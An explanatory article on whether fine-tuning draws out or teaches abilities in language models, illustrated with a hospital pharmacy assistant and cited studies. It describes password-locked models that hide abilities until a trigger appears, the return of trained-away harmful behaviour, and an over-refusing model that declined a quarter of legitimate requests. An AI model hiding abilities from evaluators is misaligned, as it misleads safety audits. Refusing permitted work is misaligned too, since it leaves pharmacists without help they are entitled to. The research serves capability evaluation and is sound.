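# Fine-tuning for new knowledge and for existing abilities in language models

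## What fine-tuning changes, and the two things it can do

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its long initial training on general text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, to adapt an assistant to a field such as pharmacy, or to change a behavior that users complain about. It can bring out something the model already has but seldom uses, such as a terser way of answering. It can also add something the model lacks, such as a fact first published after the initial training ended. Researchers disagree about how much of each it does. According to one well-known view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning almost entirely brings out what the model already has.

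### From raw text to a released model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous collection of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

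The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this is because a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given a question about the usual adult dose of ibuprofen, it may well write another question instead of answering, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into the released model.

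Few developers publish the details of every training stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another used 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning on pairs of a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning. Training the 32-billion-weight base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeat runs to find good settings.

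The 47 days of base training and the nine of post-training don't divide cleanly into knowledge and behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, presents a similar division: pretraining gives the model knowledge, and preference tuning gives it taste. But Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token middle stage of base training, to prepare the model for post-training. A "base" model may therefore already have seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and a habit that appears in post-training may have started earlier.

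### What an update does to the next word

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example texts, usually a prompt followed by a good answer. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each position as probability 1 for the word in the example and 0 for every other word. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the example's word, so the loss is close to zero when the model expects that word and grows as p falls.

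The model converts a score for each word into a probability, and the update changes each score in proportion to the target minus the current probability. The target is 1 for the word in the training example and 0 for every other word. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the example contains the first. Its score rises by 0.8 of a step, while the other two scores fall by 0.5 and 0.3. If the step size is one and nothing else interferes, the new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

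In a real model, a change made for one prompt also affects the answers to others, because every prompt runs through the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, tracks this effect in models of up to about 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The answer in the training data became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of it also became more probable at first, because they resembled the trained answer, but later became less so. The resemblance raised their probability less as the trained answer's probability approached one, and because probabilities must sum to one, the trained answer's gain pushed down the probability of everything else. Ungrammatical strings became less probable throughout.

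In the same experiments, answers from the training set kept gaining probability even when they followed the wrong question. The thesis offers this as a hypothesis for why long supervised fine-tuning can increase fabricated answers. For example, a model asked about one drug could give the dose it learned for another.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. People, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes the better-scored ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal outcome of such training as

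new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that solves a dosing problem once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 1 the trained model would be right about 3 times in a thousand. At β = 0.1 it would be right about 96 times in a hundred. The formula can therefore turn a rare success into a routine one, and the change can look sudden. But it multiplies what is there, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. *What Broke & Why* has the same limit in plain words: reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

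Both methods can adjust all the weights (full fine-tuning) or only an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA. Adapters save memory and computation but have limited capacity. *Bits That Count* shows that the amount of information the training has to store can be used to predict when LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning.

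### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The model's representation of a word, fact or trait is the pattern of numbers that encodes it. A direction is a line in the space of those numbers along which one feature, such as politeness, increases or decreases. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, without changing its weights.

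A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact or trait from a model's internal numbers. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicted which external capabilities a request called for before the model began its reply. They were right about 88 percent of the time on one of the harder of the eight classes of request. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the numbers, but not whether the model uses it when it answers.

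A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features. Only a few are active at once, and each is meant to represent one recognisable thing. Chopra (2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Gemma 3 model before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The raw internal numbers barely changed direction, with a similarity of at least 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The sparse features changed much more, with similarity falling to 0.56 in a late layer after training on a language-inference task. Some features with no apparent connection to the task also changed. The contrast probably overstates the change somewhat, because a feature counts as active only above a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off.

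Late layers change most in larger models too. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and found that the middle layers stayed stable while the final ones changed a lot. But the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. A 7-billion-weight model solved 37.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with adapters only in the middle layers, against 28 percent with adapters in every layer.

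None of these measurements shows whether the fine-tuned model gained anything it didn't already have, because a large internal change could affect only its tone, and adding a fact could take only a small one.

### Eliciting and teaching

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting from teaching. Eliciting is training or prompting that brings out an ability or fact the model already has, while teaching is training that adds information it lacked.

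It is hard to define what a language model "holds", because it gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words and so could in principle produce almost any correct answer. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and search. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, and some are rare but appear with enough sampling. Others lie behind a barrier, a chain of individually unlikely steps, and the rest are out of reach. On this account, elicitation makes a behaviour already within the budget more likely, while "capability creation", which is close to teaching, brings new behaviours within it.

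The definitions are similar but not equivalent. A model might have every fact and operation that a calculation needs and still never combine them. Such a model is missing very little information, but it lacks the ability if ability is defined by what the model can do.

Li and Liu also warn against using the training method to infer whether fine-tuning has added a new ability or drawn on an existing one. The source of the candidate answers is a better indication. Supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger model can introduce behaviour that the trained model would never have produced, even though people often think of this method as imitation. Reinforcement learning, which is often associated with discovery, mostly reshuffles existing behaviour when it is done under a tight penalty.

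A test score before training also doesn't settle whether a model already has an ability, because a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical, as Donoway and colleagues point out. Suppose two models are tested on 100 dosing problems. Model A has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, because it nearly always gives a number without working through the steps, and Model B has no chance. With one attempt at each problem, B will score zero, and A has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero too. With a thousand attempts at each, A would solve around 63 of the problems and B still none.

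A model can also score zero because it misunderstands the task. Donoway and colleagues note that "4" is a correct response to "What is 2 + 2?", but so is "a simple addition problem". A model inclined to give the second kind of reply fails an arithmetic test even though it can do arithmetic. One worked example may be enough to correct this. If there are eight equally likely readings of the task and the example fits only one, it removes three bits of uncertainty (log₂ 8 = 3), and the model can then use the arithmetic it already has. A model that can't do arithmetic would learn little from the same example beyond the format.

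Repeated sampling does not always expose a hidden ability either. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built extreme cases by training models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the abilities appear to be missing. According to the researchers' online summary, fine-tuning was the best way to bring out the abilities, prompting with a few examples worked reasonably well, and steering was not effective.

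### Four changes to a pharmacy assistant

Imagine a hospital pharmacy with an assistant built on a general language model. The staff want four changes:

- It should answer more briefly.
- It should know the drugs that regulators approved after its training data ends.
- It should solve multi-step dosing problems that it now gets wrong, such as adjusting a dose for weight and then for kidney function.
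- It should correct users who start from a false premise.

Fine-tuning a model to be brief seems to elicit an existing ability, since any pretrained model has already processed vast amounts of terse text. Ettinger and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 to give short, direct replies, partly by using preference pairs that encouraged concision.

Fine-tuning a model on the new drugs looks like a very clear case of teaching, because a model cannot recall the approved dose of a drug that appears nowhere in its training text. It can, however, make one up. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* used the Chinese licensing examination for pharmacists and found that several models invented drug names, dosages or adverse reactions when the questions were obscure. Fluent entries about unfamiliar drugs therefore don't show that the teaching has worked.

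The assistant may lack a dosing rule, or it may know all the rules but fail to combine them. These problems call for different training, and it is hard to tell which one causes the dosing errors. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reported inaccurate and inconsistent recommendations for patients with kidney impairment. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* found that five models had notable trouble with complex prescriptions in paediatrics and oncology, but did not determine whether training data, adaptation to the field or model design was the cause. Inconsistent answers weakly suggest a hidden ability, since the model is sometimes right, but guessing would also produce them.

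Correcting false premises seems to be a case of eliciting an ability the model already has, and there is decent evidence for this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models of the GPT-4 generation for text built on a false contrast, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. Telling them they were allowed to refuse gave them no pharmacological information, but it raised refusals to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 of 50 for GPT-4o.

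Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of refusing such requests. On cancer drugs that were not among the examples, its refusals rose from 12 in 100 to 100 in 100, and 79 of them gave the correct reason. The refusals also extended to requests about singers, writers and places. However, the fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance, but a pharmacist might disagree if an assistant refused one valid request in four.

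The guess about false premises also has a limit. The assistant lacks the knowledge to correct a mistaken premise about a drug approved last month until someone has taught it about the drug.

### Why the difference matters for safety

The difference between a hidden ability and an absent one is a problem for the companies and governments that test models for dangerous abilities. If an ability is absent, anyone who wants it has to supply the missing information, which Donoway and colleagues argue is a higher and more predictable barrier than bringing out a hidden ability. If the ability is only hidden, a test that misses it understates what the model can do, and someone with few resources may find it later. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

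Bringing out an ability that a model already has can take very little training. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. In *Bits That Count*, a single example sometimes unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks there included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. A dangerous skill that depends on unpublished know-how might be harder to bring out, because the model may lack some of that know-how.

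Similarly, a trait may return if training has only made it less likely rather than removed it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained small models to give safe answers and then trained them on unsafe ones. The models' safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Training on ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety also made the models less safe, and did so faster when the safety examples had all followed one template than when they were varied.

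Huang and colleagues found that harmful behaviour could come back too. They trained it into models, used benign data to train it away until scores were close to their original levels, and then trained the models on the harmful data again. The behaviour returned faster in models whose original harmful training had been longer, even though the models scored nearly the same when retraining began. The experiments covered models of up to 8 billion weights and limited training data, so it is unclear how well this holds at industrial scale. They advise against auditing a model by its behaviour alone.

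## Measuring whether training draws out an ability or teaches it

It is sensible to start by testing whether small interventions change a model's behaviour, though behaviour alone can't establish which abilities the model already has. Suppose the hospital's assistant solves 10 of 100 multi-step dosing problems. The staff can write a better prompt, then add a few worked examples to it, then fine-tune the model on a handful of examples, testing it on the same 100 problems after each step. Those problems have to stay out of the prompts and training data, or the later scores will be meaningless. For cases where these checks are inconclusive, researchers have proposed ways to measure how many bits of information the training had to supply.

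### Three cheap checks

A better prompt might tell the assistant to write out every step before giving a dose. If the score jumps to 70, the assistant already had most of the ability, because the instruction contains no pharmacology. Permission to refuse worked the same way in the acetaminophen experiments. If the score stays at 10, the staff have learned little, because another wording might have worked.

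Worked examples in the prompt show how to read the task and lay out a good answer, but they can also supply knowledge the assistant lacks. If one example states the rule for reducing a dose in kidney disease, a correct answer to the next kidney problem shows only that the assistant can apply a rule it has just read. The examples should therefore use different rules from the test problems.

Failure on a prompt with examples is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure on an instruction alone, though probably not by much. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested two base models from Meta's Llama 2 family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. They used a prompt called Urial, which contains a few example answers. It raised the 13-billion-weight model's score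 from 6.6 to 17.7 percent, but the 7-billion-weight model's only from 3.7 to 4.9. The smaller model reached 14.0 percent when the researchers retrained only its last layer, so a tester who relied on the prompt alone would have underestimated it.

How well prompting reveals an ability also depends on the task. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting recovered password-protected abilities on multiple-choice questions. But on code generation, only fine-tuning recovered them in models built with a new method that makes hidden abilities harder to recover. When a task needs a long answer, a failed prompt is probably weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

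Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is the strongest of the three checks. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability. These cases are favourable to the check because the models already had the complete ability, while an ordinary model may have only parts of it.

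In a less artificial case, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 7 and 1.5 billion weights gained little or got worse. Their loss on held-out examples still fell, because they had become better at predicting the text of such solutions without getting much better at solving problems. So the staff should judge the training by the score on the dosing problems and ignore a falling loss.

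A failure at this step is decent evidence that the model lacks the ability, but that conclusion depends on the number of examples used. The score might rise with 1,000 examples, and it would then be unclear whether the training had drawn out the ability or taught it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training nearly always draws out abilities the model already has. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, including good answers, and later training selects which kind it writes. Their evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn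 a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues blame much of the later argument on the hypothesis's wording, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to imply that a small number of examples should exhaust what fine-tuning can add. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, code, instruction following, or questions where one answer depends on another. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

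score ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times the examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. (The law has to break down somewhere, since no score can pass 100 percent.)

They then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning mistakes more closely than formatting mistakes. In mathematics that difference is small (r² of 0.98 against 0.93), so the timing of the improvements is better evidence.

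In another of their comparisons, Llama 3 8B scored 14.7 percent on GSM8K after training on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples, and 46.5 percent after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. But when GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better, it chose the *LIMA*-trained model 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K-trained one 0.24 percent. Zhou and colleagues had also relied on comparative judgements to evaluate *LIMA*, and such judgements can evidently miss a large gap in ability.

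These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for any task, but they don't show where the extra ability came from. Raghavendra and colleagues write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", and the second possibility is what defenders of the hypothesis propose. The better base models also stayed ahead at every number of examples, which suggests that pretraining still determines much of the outcome.

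Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to separate style from ability inside the model. As its last step, a language model multiplies its final list of internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token. The team trained only this matrix in a Llama 2 base model, to match the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the post-trained version. Changing this matrix can favour some words over others, but it can't alter how the model combines the earlier parts of a text, so they call whatever it recovers superficial.

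The 7- and 13-billion-weight base models gave unsafe answers to 66 and 80 percent of harmful requests. With the new matrix they gave none, just like the chat versions. On GSM8K, the smaller model with the matrix scored 14.0 percent, against 23.0 for its chat version, and the larger one scored 22.6, against 32.4. On average, the matrix recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics, and Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that post-training adds something deeper there.

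One of the researchers' examples makes their explanation of that gap harder to accept. Asked for the total cost of a bakery order, the base model ignored the quantities and added up the prices per dozen, giving 203 dollars. With the new matrix, it correctly worked out the individual costs as 204, 160 and 330 dollars, but added them up to 894 instead of 694, the total the chat model gave. The researchers attribute this error to missing reasoning and integration of context. But the new matrix, a purely "superficial" change, had replaced a wrong method with a right one, so the base model apparently already had most of what the problem needed.

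More fundamentally, an ability could sit in earlier layers, where a change to the last layer can't reach it. Chen, Perin and colleagues measured what one kind of small change can bring out, so their result is a lower bound on what the base model holds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise a similar objection, and see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that a single linear step can extract.

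### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring a length instead. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use a model with weights θ

The first length minus the second is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that, for many practical tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. Raghavendra's results no longer contradict the hypothesis, because the score is part of the definition. A short program may be enough to score 70 percent even if scoring 80 percent takes a far longer one.

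Both lengths matter because a short program can also teach the model something new. Suppose the names and doses of 20 new drugs compress to 1,000 bits. A program could put them in the assistant's prompt, and the assistant would answer questions about them perfectly. C(T, δ | θ) would be small even though the model had known none of the doses. But C(T, δ) would also be small, since a lookup table could answer the same questions without a model, so the difference would correctly be near zero.

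No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in Python and recorded each one's length, not counting the standard libraries, and its score. Some programs stored a compressed prompt, some stored compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored the trained weights of an adapter. They used the model itself to compress text, so a piece of text to which the model assigned probability p took up −log₂ p bits.

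They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B after the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before the middle stage, in which Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. With a minimal prompt, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. Most of that program was code. The bare script takes 3,704 bits for the prompting methods and 2,832 for training on stored examples, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for school mathematics. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

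The last few points took much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, and the largest programs hardly improved on that. In a separate comparison of models before and after post-training, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so that program seems to have been a whole new copy of the model. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference.

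All these lengths are upper bounds, so a short program proves that the task needs little information, but a long one may contain much more than the task needs. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits looks like a very loose bound, because the mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored the examples and repeated the training should in principle arrive at the same weights.

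Another weakness of the comparison before and after post-training is that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included GSM8K training material and data for the instruction-following test. The shorter programs may partly reflect practice on those tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this. They added translation and language inference to help separate the effect of practice from other effects of post-training, and kept their general conclusion. The 72.2 percent result doesn't have this problem because it came from a model that hadn't been post-trained.

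For most real abilities, nobody can estimate C(T, δ), the length without the model. So nobody can calculate how much information a model holds about, say, dosing problems, even when the conditional length is easy to bound.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues also count bits, but their measure can show how the count grows with the training set. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers (labels). She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code in which likely answers take fewer bits. An answer with probability 1/64 under the current model takes 6 bits, and one with probability 1/4 takes 2. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits.

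The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses on each example, each measured before the model trains on that example. Some of that total is unpredictability that the training never removed. The finished model would still need some bits for every new answer, and the average test loss gives that cost. Subtracting it for n examples leaves the excess description length:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

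Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Later passes through the data can lower L, but they add no terms to the sum.

If the answers to four dosing problems take 6, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits per answer, the total is 9 bits and the amount to subtract is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The model therefore absorbed 7 bits of useful information, 5.5 from the first example and 1.5 from the second. The other two contributed nothing, because their answers took no more bits to encode than the finished model would need for a new problem.

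Random labels are a good test of the measure. If each answer is one of four options chosen at random, every label takes 2 bits to encode before training, and every new label still takes 2 bits afterwards. For a thousand examples, the measure is therefore 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits. The model may memorise all the labels, but this changes neither total, because the first scores each label before the model has trained on it and the second uses new labels. Donoway and colleagues report that the measure fell to nearly zero when they shuffled real labels.

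The shape of the curve is what separates eliciting from teaching. In the four-problem case the model had nearly everything it needed, and further examples would leave the total at 7 bits. The bits per example would therefore fall steadily. Now suppose the pharmacy teaches the doses of 100 new drugs, with training examples picked at random from the 100. A dose costs 6 bits if the model hasn't seen the drug and nothing if it has. Donoway and colleagues' formula for tasks made up of many separate pieces gives the teaching columns here:

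| Training examples | Eliciting: total bits | Eliciting: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 180 | 7 | 0.04 | 322 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.007 | 600 | 0.6 |

After two teaching examples, the model has learned almost none of the 100 drugs, so its test loss is still close to 6 bits, and subtracting that leaves almost nothing. The bits per example peak at around 180 examples, when training has covered about 83 of the drugs, and then fall as more of the examples are repeats. The total levels off at 600 bits, or 6 bits per drug.

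Repeated wording in the answers can hide this pattern. If every training answer opens with "The recommended dose is", those words may take many bits to encode in the first example and almost none a few examples later. The measure then shows an early burst followed by a drop, which looks like eliciting even when the model has not yet learned a single dose. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, here the dose.

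Their toy cases are deliberately simple, but they also summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Bits per token fell steadily when the model already had the ability, and rose at first when it didn't. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge by teaching it multiplication through operator notation. A task that had looked like teaching then began to look like eliciting, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also links the patterns to prior knowledge through controlled experiments, and finds that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance.

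The same experiments give rough limits on how much an adapter can absorb. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the excess description length passed about 1 bit per trainable weight when training taught a new ability, and 0.01 to 0.1 bits when it drew out an existing one. For an adapter with a million weights, that means about a million bits for teaching and 10,000 to 100,000 for eliciting. Donoway and colleagues report these limits as observations and don't explain their values.

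To apply the measure to the dosing problems, the staff could fine-tune on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples and add up the losses from the first pass each time. They would then check whether the bits per example fall from the start or rise first, and run the same training with shuffled answers as a control. The training settings have to stay fixed, because a different learning rate changes the early losses and therefore the result. Overtraining can even make the result negative. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

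The number of bits can also be small when the lesson is important. For example, a rule about dialysis might save 5 bits on each question it applies to, but apply to only 2 percent of questions. It would then save an average of 0.1 bits per question, even if getting it wrong would be the assistant's most dangerous mistake. The measure also can't distinguish understanding from a statistical shortcut that happens to work on the test questions.

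### Training a handful of weights

The number of weights that training needs to change is another rough guide to how much of an ability the model lacked. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If a model scored 20 percent before training and 80 percent after full fine-tuning, this could raise its score to as much as 50 percent.

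The share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights increased. This pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes. It also held for reasoning models, and when the models used more computation to answer.

*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning (2024)* had already shown that training a random selection of weights can work surprisingly well. Training 0.1 percent of the weights of OPT-125m, a small model, gave an average score of 62.06 on eleven language tests, compared with 62.36 for training all of them. That is still about 125,000 weights, far more than in the later result. The random selection matters to the argument because searching for the best weights to train would itself put information about the task into the model.

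A hundred weights stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, which is too few to teach a model much. The limit is in the same range as the 4,358-bit program for GSM8K, which came from a quite different method, and the agreement makes it more believable that some abilities need very little information to bring them out. But "up to half" is the best case. The doses of 20 new drugs might also fit into 3,200 bits, so training a hundred weights could still teach a model a small amount.

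The size of the update needed also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91 percent on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. One plausible reason is that a model imitating worked solutions has to learn their wording as well as their method, whereas a reward only marks the answer right or wrong. A large update in supervised fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Whether reinforcement learning can also add reasoning skill is a separate dispute, largely about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

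## Changing behaviour by reweighting what the model already represents

Developers may not have to alter a model's weights if a change needs very little information. When a model already represents brevity, politeness or refusal as a direction in its activations, developers can steer it by pushing the activations along that direction as it runs. This kind of change might affect tone, answer length, rough format, refusal or choice of language. It might also make the model use a skill it has but seldom applies, such as checking a user's premise. Prompts, steering and small adapters can all produce these changes, but steering is the easiest to understand because the whole intervention is one list of numbers.

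### How steering works

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used a typical recipe on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. To apply it to brevity, the pharmacy staff would write five instructions asking for short answers and five asking for long ones. They would pair each instruction with the same 20 questions, run all 200 combinations through the model, and record its internal numbers at one middle layer (the paper used layer 15). Then they would average the numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other. Because both groups contain the same questions, the drug names should mostly cancel out, leaving the difference between short and long.

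Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, write the two steps as

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

new h = h + α × w

where h is the list of internal numbers for one token, h⁺ and h⁻ come from the two groups of examples, and α is the strength. Suppose each list had only three numbers, with averages of (0.4, −1.0, 2.0) for the short group and (1.0, −1.0, 1.2) for the long one. The difference w is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). At a strength of 3, a token with the numbers (0.9, 0.5, 1.0) becomes (−0.9, 0.5, 3.4), and the later layers continue from there.

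How well steering works depends a good deal on the layer. In the 2-billion-weight model that Wu and colleagues tested, mean-difference steering scored 0.297 out of 2 at layer 10 but 0.178 at layer 20.

The strength of the steering also matters. Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20, and for most behaviours the trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the strength increased. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompts. The steering average seems to include strengths nobody would choose, so it probably overstates the damage at a sensible setting. Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of their test instructions and measured the result on the other half, a sensible precaution for the pharmacy too.

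### Comparison with prompts and adapters

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 500 concepts, many of them close to word level, in two Gemma 2 models from Google. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion made the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA adapters 0.62 and mean-difference steering 0.24. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but that result covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

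Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that prompting has an advantage here because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. They also show that steering did poorly partly because its directions were badly chosen. When they used labelled text to select features from a sparse autoencoder and tuned each feature's strength, steering came close to the LoRA score but still fell short of prompting.

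How well steering works depends on how specific the goal is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompting on goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to make the text more redundant, a narrower one to restate each point straight away, and an exact one to include the characters "(i.e.,". For broad language goals in Gemma 2 9B, mean-difference steering scored 2.98 out of 4 and a plain prompt scored 2.72. For exact goals, steering scored 0.14 and the prompt 3.21. Steering scores also collapsed on exact goals in the other two models tested, but in those models prompts with examples slightly beat steering on broad goals.

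Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, examined side effects more closely. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and included measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average. These are some of their results for the smaller model, all on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

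| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Learned steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
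| Mean-difference steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

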